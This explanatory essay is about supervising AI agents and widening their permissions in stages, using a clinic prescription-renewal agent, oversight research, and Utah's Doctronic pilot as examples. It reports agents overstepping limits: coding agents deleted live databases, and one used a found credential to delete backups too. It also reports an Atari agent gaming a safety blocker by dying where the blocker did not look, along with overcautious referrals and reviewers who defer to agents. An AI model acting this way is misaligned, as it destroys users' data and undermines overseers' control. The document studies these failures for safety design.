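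Atkinson and Smink defend letting trainees make mistakes under supervision. They argue that every doctor will make mistakes, and that it is safer to make the first ones beside someone who can correct them. They cite a trial in which 14 medical students practised joining blood vessels. Those who worked more independently became as skilled as those under total supervision, and faster. The trial is weak evidence for letting a mistake happen to a patient. Atkinson and Smink also accept that some trainees will mainly remember the shame, so they want supervisors to ask afterwards what the trainee learned.

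Klasen, Teunissen and colleagues interviewed 15 trainees for a follow-up study, *Trainees' perceptions of being allowed to fail in clinical training*. The trainees found failure both valuable and emotionally draining. In *The butterfly effect in clinical supervision*, Klasen and Lingard (2021) report that supervisors decided by intuition, and that the reasons they gave for one decision did not predict the next. These interviews cannot show whether the trainees became better doctors, or whether the patients would have agreed that the lesson was worth it.

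The case for letting an AI agent fail on a patient is much weaker than for a resident, who will one day work alone and needs to know how a badly placed needle feels. A reviewer can stop an agent's wrong prescription, give the agent the right one, and let a copy of the agent see in a simulator what the wrong one would have done. The agent loses little by being stopped. In the banking experiment of Tablan and colleagues, agents learned more from corrections than from hearing only that they had failed.

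### Checking an agent before, during or after it acts

A reviewer can approve an agent's actions in advance, interrupt it while it works, or check a sample of its decisions afterwards. Approval in advance suits irreversible actions, such as giving an injection. Interruption works well in an operating theatre, where the supervisor can watch the surgery as it happens, but an agent may finish a task while a person is still reading about its first step. To give the reviewer time to interrupt, the operator would have to slow the agent down or build in pauses.

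Reviewing renewals afterwards usually comes too late to help the affected patient, unless the medicine is still waiting at the pharmacy. But it costs little and is good at finding recurring faults. If the clinic reviews a random 5% of its 10,000 daily renewals, a fault that affects ten patients a day has a 40% chance of appearing in the first day's sample and a 97% chance within a week, though the reviewer still has to recognise it.

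Suppose the agent makes an error in 5% of cases and a pharmacist approves or rejects every decision. If the pharmacist catches 80% of the errors, 1% of all cases go through with an error. If the pharmacist's attention slips and the share falls to half, 2.5% do. In general, with e for the agent's error rate and c for the share of errors the reviewer catches,

errors that get through = e × (1 − c).

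At 10,000 renewals a day, the slip in attention raises the number of errors from 100 to 250. If the staff make errors in 2% of renewals working without the agent, the agent and its reviewer are safer than the staff only when the reviewer catches more than 60% of the agent's errors.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. If the pharmacist catches 80% of the agent's errors but wrongly changes 1% of its correct decisions, the total error rate rises from 1% to 1.95%, which is hardly better than the staff manage alone.

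An improving agent can make its reviewer less careful. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 5% to 2%. The pharmacist sees fewer mistakes, begins to trust the agent, and catches only half of its errors, down from 80%. Errors still get through in 1% of cases, so patients are no safer.

Workload makes this more likely. Checking 10,000 renewals a day at one minute each takes 167 hours, which would require 21 pharmacists working eight hours without a break. A clinic with seven pharmacists would have only 20 seconds for each renewal. The 100 cases a day recommended earlier for the first month take less than two hours to check, which is another reason to start small.

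### Reviewers who defer to the agent

Real reviewers may catch far fewer than half of an agent's errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asked their permission before acting. Partway through each session, one request displayed a plainly dangerous command, which would not run if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of the errors in the clinic example would let 4.3% of cases through with an error, almost as many as with no reviewer.

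A pharmacist would probably do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who had already answered 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it published to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Still, its records of ordinary use suggest that many people are tired of being asked. Users approve 97% of requests, most of which are probably harmless, and 62% have switched the requests off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command.

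Experts also defer to software. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience gave them only partial protection.

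People also give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic figures from early 2026 showing that new users of Claude Code let it work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In ten Cate's terms, the experienced users have moved the agent from level 2 towards level 3.

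The rise in automatic approval doesn't show that the agent had earned more freedom. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that the software asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the settings, so part of the rise may come from people setting it up as they like. Users who distrusted the agent may have given up long before their 750th session. The figures also don't show how many harmful actions the experienced users stopped in time. A user may switch off approvals just because clicking is tedious, whereas a surgeon has usually watched a trainee operate before giving them more freedom.

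### Keeping reviewers attentive and skilled

One remedy is to ask people fewer, more important questions. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to carry out a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent submits before it starts. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. The clinic could similarly ask a pharmacist to approve the agent's plan for a patient with eight medicines, instead of eight separate renewals.

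An automatic check can also reduce the number of requests. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Adding the human testers as a second check would have helped little, because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed. They would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the automatic check's. A second reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share than usual of what the first one misses.

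Reviewers can also form their own opinion before they see the agent's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs like this on people choosing healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. People who used these designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw the suggestion with an explanation from the start, but participants liked these designs least. The method takes more of the reviewer's time, so the clinic might reserve it for high-risk drugs.

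The clinic can measure what share of errors its own reviewers catch by planting some, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that their baggage screeners check. The software has to cancel each planted prescription even if the reviewer approves it. If the pharmacists catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, since a reviewer who spots a tenfold overdose may still miss a subtle interaction between two drugs.

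People who stop doing a job also become worse at checking it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% afterwards when they worked without it. Changes in the patients or the workload may explain some of the drop. But these doctors were still examining patients themselves, and a pharmacist who only approves an agent's decisions could lose more skill.

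The obvious remedy is for reviewers to keep doing some of the work. If the clinic sets aside 5% of its 10,000 daily renewals, ten pharmacists can each handle 50 a day from start to finish without seeing the agent's answers. Nobody has established how many cases a reviewer needs to stay competent, so the clinic should keep checking whether the pharmacists catch fewer planted errors over time. The agent can also process the same 500 cases without its answers being used, and any disagreement with the pharmacists may reveal an error that reviewers have been approving.

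## Limiting what the agent may try

Reviewers catch only some of an agent's mistakes, so the operator should also block the actions that could lead to the worst ones. But every restriction limits what the agent can learn. If the clinic never lets its agent phone patients, nobody will find out whether the calls would prevent errors or confuse people.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem *safe exploration*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, listed it as one of five research problems. Common learning algorithms of the time explored by choosing actions at random or by assuming that untried actions were good. This is harmless in a video game but can crash a robot helicopter. Engineers often guarded against such accidents with fixed rules, such as making the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Fixed rules work when the designers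 can list everything that might go wrong, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. Amodei and colleagues also suggested letting an agent explore freely wherever someone could still correct a mistake, such as when the helicopter is high enough for a pilot to take over.

Some mistakes can't be corrected. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions, one that leads to good results forever and one that leads to bad results forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good outcome here without outside help, such as a list of dangerous actions, an example of safe behavior to copy, or a person to ask.

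### Capping the expected harm

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. One way to make this safer is to count harm separately and set a limit on it. Write J(π) for the total reward to expect from a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, and J_C(π) for the total cost to expect. The agent then looks for the policy that

maximises J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

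where d is the limit. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. For the clinic, the reward might be the number of renewals finished on time and the cost the number of patients harmed. The agent can't make up for harming more patients than the limit allows by working faster.

The agent should respect the limit while it is learning, not just at the end. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed an algorithm for this and tested it on simulated robots. At each update, the algorithm uses experience with the current policy to predict the reward and cost of similar policies, and picks the best one with a predicted cost below d. Such predictions become unreliable for very different policies, so a second limit, δ, restricts how far the policy can change in one step. The true cost can still exceed d, but by no more than

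√(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)².

Here γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before, and ε measures how much the new policy's choices could change later costs in the worst situation. Suppose δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and no single step can cost more than 1, so that the weighted total can't exceed 100. The formula then gives 1,400 × ε. If ε is 0.01, the overshoot is at most 14. Once ε reaches about 0.07, the formula allows an overshoot of 100, which is already the highest possible total, so it gives no protection. The practical algorithm also only approximates this update (*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, 2026).

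A more serious weakness is that the limit applies to average harm. Suppose the clinic allows an average harm score of 0.001 per renewal. One agent gives a patient a mild rash, scored 1, once in 1,000 renewals. Another causes a disaster, scored 100, once in 100,000. Both meet the limit exactly, but at 10,000 renewals a day the second agent causes a disaster about every ten days. The clinic could set a separate limit on the chance of a disaster, but checking that the chance is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 renewals without a disaster.

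The limit also covers only the harm that the operator measures. If the clinic measures harm by complaints, an agent can stay within the limit while causing kidney damage that patients don't connect with their prescriptions.

### Staying close to existing practice

Most operators already have a way of doing the work whose results they know. With this as a *baseline policy*, they can let the agent experiment only as long as the overall results stay close to the baseline's. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, made this precise for bandit problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly between options with unknown returns, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Their example is a company that wants to try new designs for its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. After every round t, the learner must satisfy

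total return so far ≥ (1 − a) × what the baseline would have returned by then,

where a is the share that the company is willing to lose.

Suppose the baseline earns 100 a week and a = 0.05. Each ordinary week earns 100 when the condition requires only 95, which adds 5 to a reserve. A trial that could lose a whole week's return has to wait until the reserve can cover it. If the first such trial takes place in week t, the total will be at least 100(t − 1), so the condition is

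100(t − 1) ≥ 95t, which gives t ≥ 20.

If the trial in week 20 earns nothing, the total stays at 1,900, exactly 95% of the baseline's 2,000, and the next trial has to wait until week 40. If it earns 110, the total rises to 2,010, and the company can run another trial in week 21, because the total would stay above the required 1,995 even if that trial earned nothing.

Smaller trials can start immediately. If the company tries the new design on only 5% of its visitors, it can lose at most 5 a week, which the condition permits from the first week. Similarly, a clinic with 10,000 renewals a day could give an agent 500 of them right away. But these calculations apply only if the worst outcome of a trial is earning nothing. If a failure could also lead to a claim for 2,000, a whole-week trial would have to wait until week 420, about eight years.

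Because the true returns aren't known in advance, Wu and colleagues' algorithm calculates a plausible range for each option's average return in each round. It picks the option with the highest upper end, then checks whether the total would still satisfy the condition if every option earned only the lower end of its range. If not, it uses the baseline for that round. The operator can choose the probability, such as 95%, that the condition holds in every round. The algorithm also works when the baseline's average return is unknown at the start, though it performs slightly worse.

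A stricter condition slows learning. The extra loss compared with learning freely is roughly proportional to 1/a. Tightening a from 0.05 to 0.01 therefore makes that extra loss about five times as large and delays the first whole-week trial from week 20 to week 100. At a = 0, the learner can't try anything that might turn out worse than the baseline.

The guarantee also covers only average returns, so bad luck can still push the actual total below the required level. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the condition to the returns the learner actually receives. The condition also lets a learner offset later losses with past gains. A company can do this with revenue, but a clinic can't justify a week of bad care for some patients with nineteen weeks of good care for others. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026)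 uses a stricter version in which every round has to reach the required share of the baseline, which suits patients better.

Returning to the baseline also doesn't always repair the damage. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that an agent's actions can lead to a situation where even the baseline does badly. If the clinic's agent wrongly stops a blood thinner and the patient has a stroke, handing the case back to the staff won't undo the stroke.

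*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far an agent can depart from a baseline on each decision. The method caps the probability of each action at a multiple, β, of its probability under the baseline, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose doctors give drug A to 80% of similar patients and drug B to 20%, while the agent would choose 10% and 90%. With β = 0.5, the caps are 40% and 10%, so the agent's probabilities become 10% and 10%, or 50% each after rescaling. The method starts close to the baseline and raises β step by step. At each step it estimates the harm by reweighting the baseline's past results, much as in off-policy evaluation, and adds a margin for uncertainty. It stops before the estimate passes the operator's limit.

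In one test, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated problem in molecular design. Without the method, more than 80% of its proposals eventually broke the rules. With a moderate limit, fewer proposals broke them and the model found slightly better sequences, apparently because it wasted fewer attempts. The guarantee covers only the average over all cases, and it holds only while the mix of cases stays the same. A drug that no doctor has prescribed has a cap of zero, so the agent never tries it, however good it might be.

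### Blocking dangerous actions

To prevent a disaster, the operator can check each action before it takes effect and block dangerous ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) calls such a check a shield. The shield compares each proposed action with written rules and a simplified model of the environment. It does not depend on how the agent works, so the operator can keep the same shield when the agent's model changes. In the paper's experiments, agents with a shield did at least as well as agents without one. The main drawback is that somebody has to know, at least roughly, which actions are dangerous in which situations.

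Designers also have to decide how likely harm must be before a shield intervenes. The shield in *Follow the STARs* (2025) intervenes only if the agent would otherwise be certain to break a rule. This keeps interference to a minimum, but a clinic would also want to block a prescription with a one in ten chance of causing a bleed.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to teach a program to imitate a person's decisions about what to block. Their agents learned to play three Atari video games. For the first four and a half hours, a researcher watched every frame of the slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The program, called the Blocker, then learned from these decisions and took over. The researchers set it to err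 toward blocking too much rather than too little.

In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers. The agents with oversight learned both games well without causing a catastrophe, while agents without it caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the Blocker cut deaths from 50 to one per 10,000 frames.

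An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed. The agent could score more by dying and repeating the first level than by going on to the second, so getting past the Blocker could raise its score. After 16 million frames, it learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen and die there, in a position the Blocker didn't classify as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training examples, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A clinic that rewards its agent for finishing renewals quickly could have the same problem if the agent learns which wording gets a risky renewal past an automatic check.

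Penalties without blocking never made the agents fully safe. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, it attempted the catastrophe about once in 100 games, because it kept forgetting how bad the result was. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off both its learning and the randomness in its choices. An agent whose weights keep changing will therefore need blocking long after it seems to have learned to avoid the catastrophe.

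Saunders and colleagues estimated how much human time this kind of training takes:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples, or a little over four hours. Examples were easy to collect because the agent attempted catastrophes often at first. If it had already been fairly safe, with one attempt in 100,000 observations, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, the estimate was at least a year. If the clinic's agent proposes a dangerous renewal once in 10,000 cases, a pharmacist would have to read 1.2 million renewals to find 120 examples. At a minute each, that is 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work.

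The clinic can find examples much faster by generating dangerous cases in a simulator, as Saunders and colleagues suggest. Newer robot systems automate more of the supervisor's job. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second agent learns when to step in, what to do instead and when to hand back control, and a person remains available as a last resort.

A person could prevent every catastrophe in the Atari experiment at the last moment, but some harm builds up over many steps. An agent might raise a patient's opioid dose slightly at each renewal, and every increase could look acceptable by itself. To catch this, the check has to compare the new dose with the dose a year ago as well as with the last one.

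### Asking before acting

An agent that recognises an unfamiliar situation can ask a human mentor what to do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. However, Plaut and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent can come to perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn and what is right in one situation is also roughly right in similar ones.

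The agent can still need to ask a very large number of questions. Over T cases, the number grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a case. Ignoring constant factors, a million cases would need about 32,000 questions if each case could be described by one number, and about 530,000 if it took ten. A prescription renewal depends on far more than ten. The agent would also have to judge perfectly how similar two cases are, which no current system can do. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but note that starting with existing records could greatly reduce the number of questions.

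Many language-model agents don't ask at all. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) gave agents 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, the user asked for a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin to be raised but didn't say by how much. A careful agent would check the patient's records first. All 19 open-weight models in the study usually acted at the first opportunity. Extra training made four of them much safer, but also less helpful. They didn't learn to gather information and then offer the user clear options, although the training data contained examples of this. Stronger models may do better, since GPT-5 mini, which Plaut used as a judge, performed well on both safety and helpfulness.

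Agents can learn to explore before starting a task. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simulated settings, such as a household, and rewarded them for the share of important places, objects and rules they discovered. The agents then wrote a summary and used it to complete tasks, with better results than agents trained only on the tasks. But the reward did not penalize damage. In a clinic's live system, an agent exploring this way could press every button to see what it does. The agent should explore a copy of the system or have read-only access.

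*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents are least safe at the start of a conversation and become safer after a few ordinary tasks. With little effort, the clinic could begin each session with some completed renewals from its records. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) proposes a guard that keeps learning from live experience. This could help against unforeseen dangers, but the operator would then have two systems that are still learning.

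The findings about asking, exploring and warming up come from tests and don't guarantee how an agent will behave in the next deployment. Prinster and colleagues offer a guarantee and applied it to a language model, but that model had 14 million parameters. The smallest model that Plaut retrained has 500 times as many. The method from Prinster and colleagues also requires the probability that the agent would choose each action, which an operator who rents a closed model often can't find out. For now, operators have to rely mainly on limits outside the model.

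### When an agent destroys live data

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test version and destroyed it. The developer had given the agent unrestricted permissions. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agent admitted the mistake and that backups restored only part of the data.

Three months earlier, a Cursor coding agent had deleted a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) adds that the agent was doing a routine task for the start-up PocketOS when it found a credential in the company's code. It used the credential to reach the live database, and deleted the backups as well.

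Nobody could have read a warning and stepped in within nine seconds. A better average record wouldn't have helped the developer who lost data in July either. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a security company that sells protection against such accidents, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. It's unclear how likely an accident is without knowing how many agents are in use.

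### Controls for a working agent

Both accidents would have been much less likely if the agents had worked in a separate test system that contained no password or key to the live one. The database's permissions should enforce the limit, so that a forbidden command is blocked even if the agent mistakes the live system for the test one. A "test" label isn't enough, since an agent can misread it, and neither is an instruction to leave live data alone. The operator should also keep backups under an account that the agent can't reach, and practise restoring them.

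When the agent must act on live data, the operator can make its actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files in an archive for 30 days. The clinic can hold each prescription renewal for an hour before sending it to the pharmacy, and the agent can renew a medicine for two weeks instead of three months. Reversibility usually has a deadline, though. A prescription is easy to cancel until the patient takes the first pill, so the delay helps only if a person or program checks the prescription in the meantime.

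Irreversible actions should need a second approval, from a person or a separate check that wasn't involved in planning them. The request should include a plain description of what will be lost, such as "this deletes 40,000 patient records", because a reviewer can easily miss the danger in a line of code. These requests have to be rare so that reviewers keep reading them.

Spending caps limit the damage from actions that look harmless one at a time. An agent with a cap of $500 per order can place ten orders, so it also needs a daily cap. The copies need a joint one:

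greatest possible loss = copies × daily cap × days until someone notices.

A fault shared by 200 copies, each with a daily cap of $500, could cost $3 million if it goes unnoticed for 30 days. A joint cap of $5,000 a day would reduce this to $150,000. The clinic can limit other risks the same way, for example by capping the total number of patients whose blood thinners the copies may change in a day.

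Blocking an action isn't always safe either. If the software refuses to renew an epilepsy drug and nobody follows up, the patient may have a seizure. Every block therefore needs a safe alternative, such as a short emergency supply and a message to the pharmacist. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes the difficulty of finding something safe for an agent to do while it waits for a person.

The operator should record every proposal the limits block, because each one shows what the agent would have done, at no risk to anyone. If pharmacists judge that 98 of the last 100 blocked dose changes were correct, the limit may be too strict, though the two errors could still justify it if they would have killed someone.

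### Limits on learners in medicine

Medicine uses many of the same controls. A surgeon who runs into trouble during a keyhole operation can switch to open surgery, much as an agent can return to a baseline. But switching helps only before an irreversible step. In keyhole gallbladder removal, a surgeon can injure the patient for life by mistaking the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own duct and cutting it. Surgeons therefore learn not to cut anything until they have cleared the area and can see only two structures entering the gallbladder. If they can't get that view, they stop and choose a safer procedure or call a colleague.

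Most doctors in English hospitals may not inject chemotherapy into the fluid around the spine. Hospitals keep a register of the staff who may, because patients have died after doctors injected a drug there that belongs in a vein. The rule's designers knew to restrict this injection because such accidents had already happened. After the PocketOS accident, operators can likewise add stray credentials to the list of things to remove before an agent starts work.

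Medicine protects patients mostly by limiting which cases a learner gets, rather than by listing forbidden actions. A senior surgeon gives a beginner a slim patient with simple anatomy and keeps the difficult cases. Human learners need few explicit prohibitions. For example, hospitals don't have to tell new doctors not to delete patient records. An agent may have read a lot about why that is wrong and still delete them if it believes it is looking at a test system.

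Easy cases are also harder to choose for an agent than for a trainee surgeon. Surgeons know what beginners find difficult because they were once beginners. But an agent may handle a rare drug interaction correctly and then fail on a routine renewal because the clinic's form has two date fields. The clinic should therefore start with the types of cases on which the agent agreed with the staff during shadow running, even if a pharmacist would have called some of them hard.

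## Widening the agent's permissions in stages

Once an agent has handled its first easy cases well, the operator must decide what else it may do and who still needs to check its work. Hospitals make the same decision about every doctor they take on, one procedure at a time, through a process called privileging.

### How a hospital grants privileges

An American hospital first verifies a doctor's training directly with the medical school, residency programme and licensing board, because applicants sometimes exaggerate. It also searches a national database of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. The doctor then requests privileges to perform specific procedures from a list, and senior colleagues decide which requests the training supports.

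For the first few cases, a colleague often watches the doctor or checks the records afterwards. This is usually part of a focused evaluation. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, requires one for every new privilege, even for a surgeon with twenty years' experience elsewhere. After that, the hospital reviews each doctor's results at least once a year. Privileges expire after two or three years, and the hospital can refuse to renew those the doctor rarely uses.

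Hardly anyone has tested whether privileging prevents harm. Nearly every hospital has to do it, so researchers have no similar hospitals without it to compare. The best indirect evidence concerns watching people work. In *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2013), John Birkmeyer and colleagues asked 20 Michigan surgeons for one video each of a keyhole stomach bypass. Other surgeons rated the technique without knowing whose video it was. The complication rate was 14.5% for patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2% for patients of the highest-rated quarter. A colleague can evidently learn a lot about a surgeon by watching even one operation, though the study didn't test whether acting on the ratings would protect patients.

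Privileging also depends on hospitals being honest with each other. In 2012, a Texas hospital let the neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch resign after one of his patients died and others were seriously injured. It gave him a letter saying it had never restricted his privileges. A second hospital granted him temporary privileges, and another patient died. An operator who buys an agent should therefore ask the vendor about the agent's failures at other sites as well as its successes.

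Critics often call the required numbers of cases arbitrary. American guidelines for colonoscopy long suggested that trainees do at least 140 before anyone judged their competence. *Colonoscopy training in gastroenterology fellowships* (Spier et al., 2010) followed 11 trainees and found that none was competent after 140 colonoscopies and all were after 500. A case count measures how much practice a doctor has had, and some doctors need far more practice than others.

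### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has handled n independent cases without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent handles n cases without a serious failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its serious failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20, and the formula is accurate enough once n is above about 30. After 100 cases without a serious failure, the rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 250 it could be 1.2%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such cases. One serious failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, so one in 250 cases gives a limit of 1.9%.

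By this standard, a hospital that has a colleague watch a surgeon's first five operations learns almost nothing from the count, since five clean cases are compatible with a failure rate of 45%. The hospital relies on the surgeon's years of supervised training and on what the colleague sees. An agent has not been through a residency, and its reasoning is harder to judge by watching than a surgeon's technique, so the operator has to rely more on numbers.

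The limit is too low if reviewers miss failures. When they catch a share c of failures, the limit becomes 3/(c × n), so if they catch half, 250 apparently clean cases show only that the failure rate is below 2.4%. Repeat patients also weaken the evidence. If the 250 renewals come from 100 patients and errors for the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the formula used earlier for copies of an agent makes them equivalent to about 143 independent cases, which raises the limit from 1.2% to 2.1%.

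The same arithmetic can set the size of the next stage. If an agent with n clean cases goes on to handle N more that nobody checks beforehand, the expected number of serious failures could be as high as

3 × N / n.

If each stage is as large as all the earlier ones combined, the number of possible failures per stage stays at 3. An agent with 250 clean cases would then handle another 250, then 500, then 1,000, and would pass 30,000 in total after seven such stages. At 10,000 renewals a day, the clinic could finish even the largest stage in under two days, but it has to wait 30 days for the outcomes of each, so the whole sequence takes at least seven months. Whether 3 possible failures are acceptable depends on how severe they are. A clinic might accept three rashes, but if the failure is a fatal bleed, a person should keep approving those cases in advance.

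### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah has tried widening an AI's permissions in stages with real patients. A state programme can suspend particular rules for companies that want to test AI products. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

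The first medical company in the programme was Doctronic, which already ran a health chatbot. Its pilot went live in January 2026 under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft", both sides signed it in October 2025. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the number of permitted drugs at 191. They include common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, along with contraceptives and blood thinners. Controlled substances and injections are excluded.

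A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software looks up the latest prescription in Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves the renewal. If anything doesn't, or if the patient asks for a doctor, it must pass the case to one. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a doctor.

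The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision after it is made. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Press accounts of these phases differ from the signed agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, and Fierce Healthcare reported that the second phase would check only 10% of cases. The agreement requires review of 250 patients in total, then all 1,000 in the second phase. The total of 250 matters because, spread over 191 drugs, it is little more than one patient per drug. If ten of them took blood thinners and all ten renewals went well, the failure rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. Reviewing 250 renewals in each category, as *Fortune* described,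 would have been much safer for the less common drugs.

The agreement also lists what the company has to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it doesn't specify how good the results must be. The state has said that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before moving to the second phase. Without a numerical threshold, the company and the state could disagree about whether the same results are good enough.

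### The first results

During the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9% of cases, that doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate for 97% of recommended renewals. Accounts give either 91% or 97% as the rate at which doctors agreed with the AI. Both figures come from the state's data sheet, and the explanation of the difference comes from Fierce Healthcare.

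The rate of agreement was therefore 91%. The second doctor accepted about two-thirds of the disputed cases but saw no others, so the extra review could only raise the figure. If second doctors had also reviewed the renewals that the first had accepted, they would probably have questioned some of them.

A reviewer's disagreement with the AI doesn't necessarily mean that the AI was wrong. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. The AI was also more likely to be too cautious than too bold. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors considered 31% of its referrals overcautious. That works out to about six questioned renewals and nine unnecessary referrals, in the doctors' judgment, for every 100 requests.

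These results are encouraging for an early phase, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Before the launch, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time. Agreement was clearly lower for renewing long-term medication, which is a different task.

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with reviewers as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses that someone might exploit to trick the system, though the state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. There was no robust evidence of benefit yet.

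### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the pilot only after its launch, urged the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that a renewal isn't a clerical task, because a doctor has to consider each time whether the drug still works, whether the dose is still right and whether any new drugs interact with it. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment may stay on an unsuitable treatment for years.

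The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. The board addressed that objection on May 21, when the members present voted unanimously to ratify the letter, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

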